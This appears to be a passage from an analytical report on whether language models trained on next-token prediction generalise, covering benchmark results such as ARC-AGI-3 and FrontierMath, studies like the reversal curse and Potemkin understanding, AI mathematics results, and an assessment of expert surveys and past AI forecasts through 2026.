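GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 that summer, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The low score puzzled its developers, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. Keeping that reasoning, and compressing the record when it grew too long, tripled the scores.

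GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the games two months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning. In the second setting, with the most reasoning allowed, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In the first setting, it wrote notes on objects, rules and plans in its own algebraic shorthand.

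I think the higher figure is the better measure of understanding, because a person playing the game doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. Still, it doesn't show how the model became so good. OpenAI could have trained it on many similar invented games, and a test score can't rule that out.

The method isn't confined to one company. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Its agents try short sequences of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so anything the system learned about a game was in its prompt or files.

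### A thousand moves without a mistake

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) argued that reasoning models fail completely once a problem passes a certain complexity. It tested them on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs, one at a time, between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to about zero by around ten discs, and giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Beyond some point they also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

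Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the experiment partly measured how much a model could write. He also pointed out that some puzzles in another task, river crossing, had no solution, so the models failed whatever they answered. When he asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote one.

The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but the objection about length explains only some of the other failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limit of 64,000, while the solution for 13 discs takes more than 80,000. Occasional wrong moves could explain many of the failures on puzzles that fit within the limit. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish seven discs 88% of the time but ten discs only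 36% of the time.

Later that year Meyerson and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that language models could complete a 20-disc puzzle. They split it into 1,048,575 moves and chose each one by a vote among repeated runs of a small model. The result shows that errors need not accumulate, but because people supplied the strategy and the division into steps, it doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution itself. In practice the failure has gone, since any current model can write a ten-line program that solves the puzzle.

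### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can also say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts like this one. The model gave the right name 97% of the time when a question followed the order of the training sentence, but almost never when the question reversed it. In the reversed case, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

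A milder version of the problem appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent (such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

The cause is fairly clear. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but it doesn't make A more probable after B. A model can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so this failure of consistency comes from how training stores facts, not from the model's ability to reason with them.

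*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse largely disappears when a model also trains on text with the word order reversed. Search engines also help, because they put the missing fact in the prompt. But the problem persists with ordinary next-token prediction. In Detkov and Thomson's 2026 experiments, models that learned who someone's parent was still couldn't name the parent's child. Nobody seems to have repeated the original test on the latest frontier models. A new version would need freshly invented facts, because the original test made Mary Lee Pfeiffer well known.

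### Correct explanations, wrong examples

GPT-4o could explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and it could then recognise the mistake. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

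"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but often failed to apply concepts they had correctly defined. Their failure rate, scaled so that random guessing scores 100%, was 55% for recognising examples and 40% for both writing and editing them.

Exams for people rely on the assumption that someone who can define a concept can usually use it. If that doesn't hold for models, a high exam score is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. Students also recite definitions they can't apply, but the study didn't measure how often. In a separate check, models generated examples of a concept and then judged whether those examples fit it. GPT-4o often rejected its own examples, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely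 did. That suggests reasoning makes models more consistent, but it doesn't show that the examples were right. Comparable figures don't seem to exist for the frontier models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

### What removed the failures

| Failure | What removed it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with new names, numbers or extra steps | Largely scale | Drops in small models |
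| Sums with irrelevant remarks | Newer training, and better test questions | Little, on questions that are clearly fair |
| New puzzles and games | RL, longer reasoning and memory between moves | Lower scores when the model loses its earlier reasoning |
| Long exact procedures | Programs, or checking each step | Errors in long answers written without help |
| Facts learned in one direction | Reversed training text, or search | The failure itself, under ordinary next-token training |
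| Concepts explained but misapplied | Possibly reasoning, in part | Unknown for the newest models |

Scale alone clearly explains only the first of these improvements. These tests therefore support pretraining combined with RL, and give little support to pretraining alone. Scaling next-token prediction still matters, because RL depends on a good base model.

### The mathematics of 2026

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. One published sample problem, from an easier tier, is to find a particular polynomial of degree 19 and its value at 19. When Tier 4, the hardest set, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark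 and has had access to many of its problems, so familiarity with them may have raised the score.

Open problems avoid this weakness because a model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. This result is especially useful because a model that merely repeated what mathematicians had written about the problem would have answered that the conjecture was probably true.

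There have been many such results, so they are unlikely to be lucky exceptions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

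This is the strongest evidence in this report that models trained first on prediction can go beyond their training text. The proofs use known methods, as human proofs do, but they required finding the right combination of methods. A long proof also fails if one essential step is wrong. It is no longer plausible that these models only retrieve and lightly adapt what people have written.

The proofs are weaker evidence that the models are reliable. A mathematician can let a model try a problem a thousand times and keep the one attempt that works. A model that succeeds that rarely would be useless for a task where the first answer has to be right and nobody can check it. People also worked closely with the models on some of the results. For example, Faisal credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

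Mathematical results are even weaker evidence of understanding in other subjects, because mathematics suits RL unusually well and everything relevant to a problem can be written down. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a famous conjecture but did badly at games that people with no special training could finish. Part of that gap came from how the test handled memory, and GPT-6 Astra closed most of the rest within months. Even so, Sol was excellent at mathematics but poor at learning something unfamiliar.

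### Where generalisation is still uneven

In 2025 Sutskever complained that models did well on hard tests and then failed at simple work. Software offers the best current comparison because developers have aimed so much RL at it. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, which requires more than passing automatic tests. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, with 49.1%. This shows that meeting maintainers' standards remains much harder for models than answering FrontierMath questions. But benchmark designers choose tasks that current models find hard, so the score doesn't mean that half of a model's everyday programming is unacceptable.

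The gap may be wider where success depends on judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, random variation can easily move a score by ten points, so this isn't good evidence that newer models are getting worse. But the scores don't show the rapid improvement seen in mathematics. We would expect this difference if RL mainly improves abilities that a program can score.

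Performance also depends heavily on the software around the model. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when it keeps its reasoning and 70.3% when it has to rely on its own notes. Gemini 4 scores 97.5% and 49.8% in the same two settings. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the notes setting with 81.2%. A person who understood a game should be able to write notes good enough to continue from, so the lower scores reveal a weakness, but it matters only when a system discards the model's reasoning.

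The evidence on speed of learning, however, has moved against Sutskever, who thought models needed far more practice than people. Astra learned most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people did. These were short games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize itself stresses that they lack the complexity of the real world. The learning was also temporary, because the model's parameters didn't change. A harder test would give a model a job for several weeks, with no retraining, and measure whether it improves as quickly as a new employee and still remembers at the end what it learned in the first week.

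## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Tests of existing models can't show how much better the next ones will be, so many people rely on expert opinion. In the best-known survey, about three quarters of AI researchers doubted that scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). How much weight those doubts deserve depends on the question the researchers were asked and on how well experts have predicted AI so far.

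### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran a survey for a report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

In all, 475 people took part. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth of all respondents were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body, while AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that 36% answered the questions on its topic. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% comes from between 150 and 260 people. In a sample of that size, chance alone could move the result by five to seven percentage points.

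Self-selection could shift the result further. People with strong views on AGI were probably keener to answer, and AAAI's members may not be typical of the people who build language models. About 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind Marcus recommends. That estimate already looks too high, because the models that proved new theorems in 2026 are neural networks, though they can also run programs and proof checkers.

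The AAAI question also differs from the bet on scaling, because AAAI asked only whether scaling would be sufficient for general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates that question from whether scaling will keep making models more capable. A researcher who expected every larger model to beat the last could still have answered "very unlikely", for instance because they thought AGI would also have to learn on the job. Hassabis might well have answered "unlikely" despite his company's heavy investment in scaling.

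"Current AI approaches" is also broader than next-token prediction, since it includes RL. Anyone who thinks that all current methods together will fall short of AGI must also think that pretraining alone will. The 76% therefore suggests that many researchers doubted pretraining would lead to AGI, but it doesn't show that they expected models to stop improving.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a report that listed poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no lasting memory of events among the weaknesses of language models. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so the criticism of their planning is now less accurate than the one about continual learning.

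Small changes in wording can make the same profession sound far more optimistic. In another survey of researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That statement mentioned neither scaling nor a date, so someone could consistently agree with both it and the AAAI majority.

### What experts expected in 2026

No survey from 2026 seems to repeat the AAAI question. The closest update comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting political events). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May.

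The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying each by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

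Experts had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 since the previous summer, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Superforecasters moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89. None of these questions specified how progress would happen, so the answers could reflect growing confidence in scaling, in RL or in methods not yet invented.

One of the panel's questions is poorly suited to detecting belief in a plateau. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post by a critic of the survey, objects that panellists had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. No option covered less progress than the slow scenario.

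Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This suggests that many of them don't expect development to stall by itself, but the result is a more direct measure of their worry than of their expectations.

### Who was wrong, and by how much

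Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
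|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
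| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath. He had expected models to score 97% in 2030, but they got close to that more than three years early. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

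Forecasters did worst on open mathematics problems. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems that each carry a million-dollar award, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given it a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027.

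The LEAP panel was less pessimistic. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), put the median expert's chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2040 at 60%. An early success is consistent with that forecast but should have surprised the people who made it, because if the 60% were spread evenly over 15 years, the chance of success in the first year would be only 4%. Panellists who gave low figures often argued that language models were fundamentally incapable of such work, while most of those who gave high ones thought incremental improvements would be enough.

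This record is a reason to discount the AAAI result somewhat, because its respondents came from the same profession as those who said 2054 and answered at about the same time. But it doesn't justify the opposite conclusion, since researchers could be wrong by decades about mathematics and still be right that current methods don't lead to AGI.

The 2026 LEAP round may already contain another underestimate. When it opened, the longest software task that a model completed 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters, who had previously expected the slowest progress, expected models to reach eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

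The superforecasters' earlier record may be partly due to how they qualify. A reply in the discussion of Todd's 2025 post, *The case for AGI by 2030*, points out that they were selected for predicting near-term politics, and that their 2022 forecasts of computing power were badly wrong.

Todd's misses are not independent. The same improvement in reasoning models raised scores on both mathematics and programming tests, so several of the misses may stem from one wrong assumption. The forecasts also covered 18 months of unusually fast progress, which would make anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look skilled.

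The forecasts also missed by much more on tests than on economic measures. Revenue reached its forecast level about five months early and AI-assisted work was less than two points above its forecast, while FrontierMath scores were years ahead of theirs. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

### Predictions of a plateau

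A fair comparison between sceptics and lab leaders needs one standard for both. Here a forecast counts as right or wrong only if it gives a checkable event and a date, and either the date has passed or the event has happened. Many of the best-known predictions do not meet this standard.

Marcus's 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* gives examples of systems failing on unusual cases. One system labelled an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it, and another mistook an overturned bus for a snowplough. The title suggests that progress was about to stop, but it gives no date, and "wall" could mean several things.

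If Marcus meant that prediction would stop improving, GPT-4's lower loss contradicted that within about a year. If he meant that ability would stop rising, every capability index since then contradicts that claim. If he meant that scaling alone would never make neural networks dependable on unfamiliar cases, whether he was right is still partly open. Someone who predicted in 2023 that OpenAI's loss was about to level off would have seemed right for almost three years, even though the models' abilities rose a great deal in that time.

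Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, also from 2022, made a safer claim. AGI did not arrive in the next few years, so the headline was right on any ordinary reading of "imminent". But that is little evidence of a plateau, since models improved enormously without reaching AGI. The article was partly a response to a DeepMind executive who had declared that "the game is over" in the search for AGI. That claim also had no date, and it deserves no more credit than the claim about a "wall".

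More specific sceptical forecasts have done badly. Epoch AI's 2022 projection that high-quality text would run out in about 2024 was wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of mathematical breakthrough that came the next year. Todd reports that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Other sceptics predicted that the money would run out. Luu checks the claims of one widely cited critic in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" and argued that large technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron's description has no deadline, but a dying company would be expected to shrink. These figures help show whether companies can keep paying for larger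 training runs, but they don't show whether those runs will keep producing understanding-like behaviour.

### Predictions by lab leaders

Optimists have done little better by the same standard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by August 2026.

| Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Right |
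| AI makes radiologists obsolete (Geoffrey Hinton) | 2021 | Wrong |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | 2025 | Wrong |
| AI is smarter than any human (Elon Musk) | 2025 | Wrong |
| AI agents join the workforce (Sam Altman, OpenAI) | 2025 | Wrong |

One in five is a poor score, but the ledger is meant to record the "loudest" predictions, and people remember bold claims better than sensible ones. Even if the five were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. Some verdicts also depend on how the prediction is interpreted. Programmers were already using coding agents in 2025, so a generous judge might have counted Altman's prediction as correct.

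Grading forecasts only as right or wrong also hides how far off they were. Under Todd's rule, a leader who promised something in six months might be wrong by a year at most, while the median researcher was wrong about mathematics by 28 years. Hinton's and Musk's predictions do worse under the rule, and it wouldn't help with forecasts whose dates keep moving. A commenter on Todd's 2025 post suspects technology executives of updating their forecasts so that the breakthrough is always the same number of years away. Comparing each leader's successive forecasts would test this suspicion better than grading the famous ones separately.

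Detailed scenarios are harder to reinterpret afterwards. AI 2027, published in April 2025, described a rapid takeoff in AI month by month. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75%, a rate at which 12 months of predicted progress takes 16 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the leading AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion according to Todd.

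### Right for the wrong reason

Even an accurate forecast of AI progress may be weak evidence about next-token prediction. In March 2025 Todd argued that pretraining, RL, longer reasoning and better software around the models would all keep working through 2028. He counts this as correct so far. But a FrontierMath score can rise when only some of the four are working, and for most of 2025 OpenAI's models improved with almost no fall in loss. Someone who forecast high scores because they believed in pretraining would have been largely wrong about why the scores rose.

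Forecasters' errors are consistent with a large role for reinforcement learning (RL). They most underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and were much closer on how widely people would use AI at work. But slow adoption could produce the same pattern, since companies take time to change how they operate even when a model is good enough.

A forecast about pretraining alone must address a base model's loss, or its abilities when post-training is held fixed. OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss is one of the few such forecasts on record. Outside forecasters had little chance to build a similar record while AI companies kept their loss figures secret.
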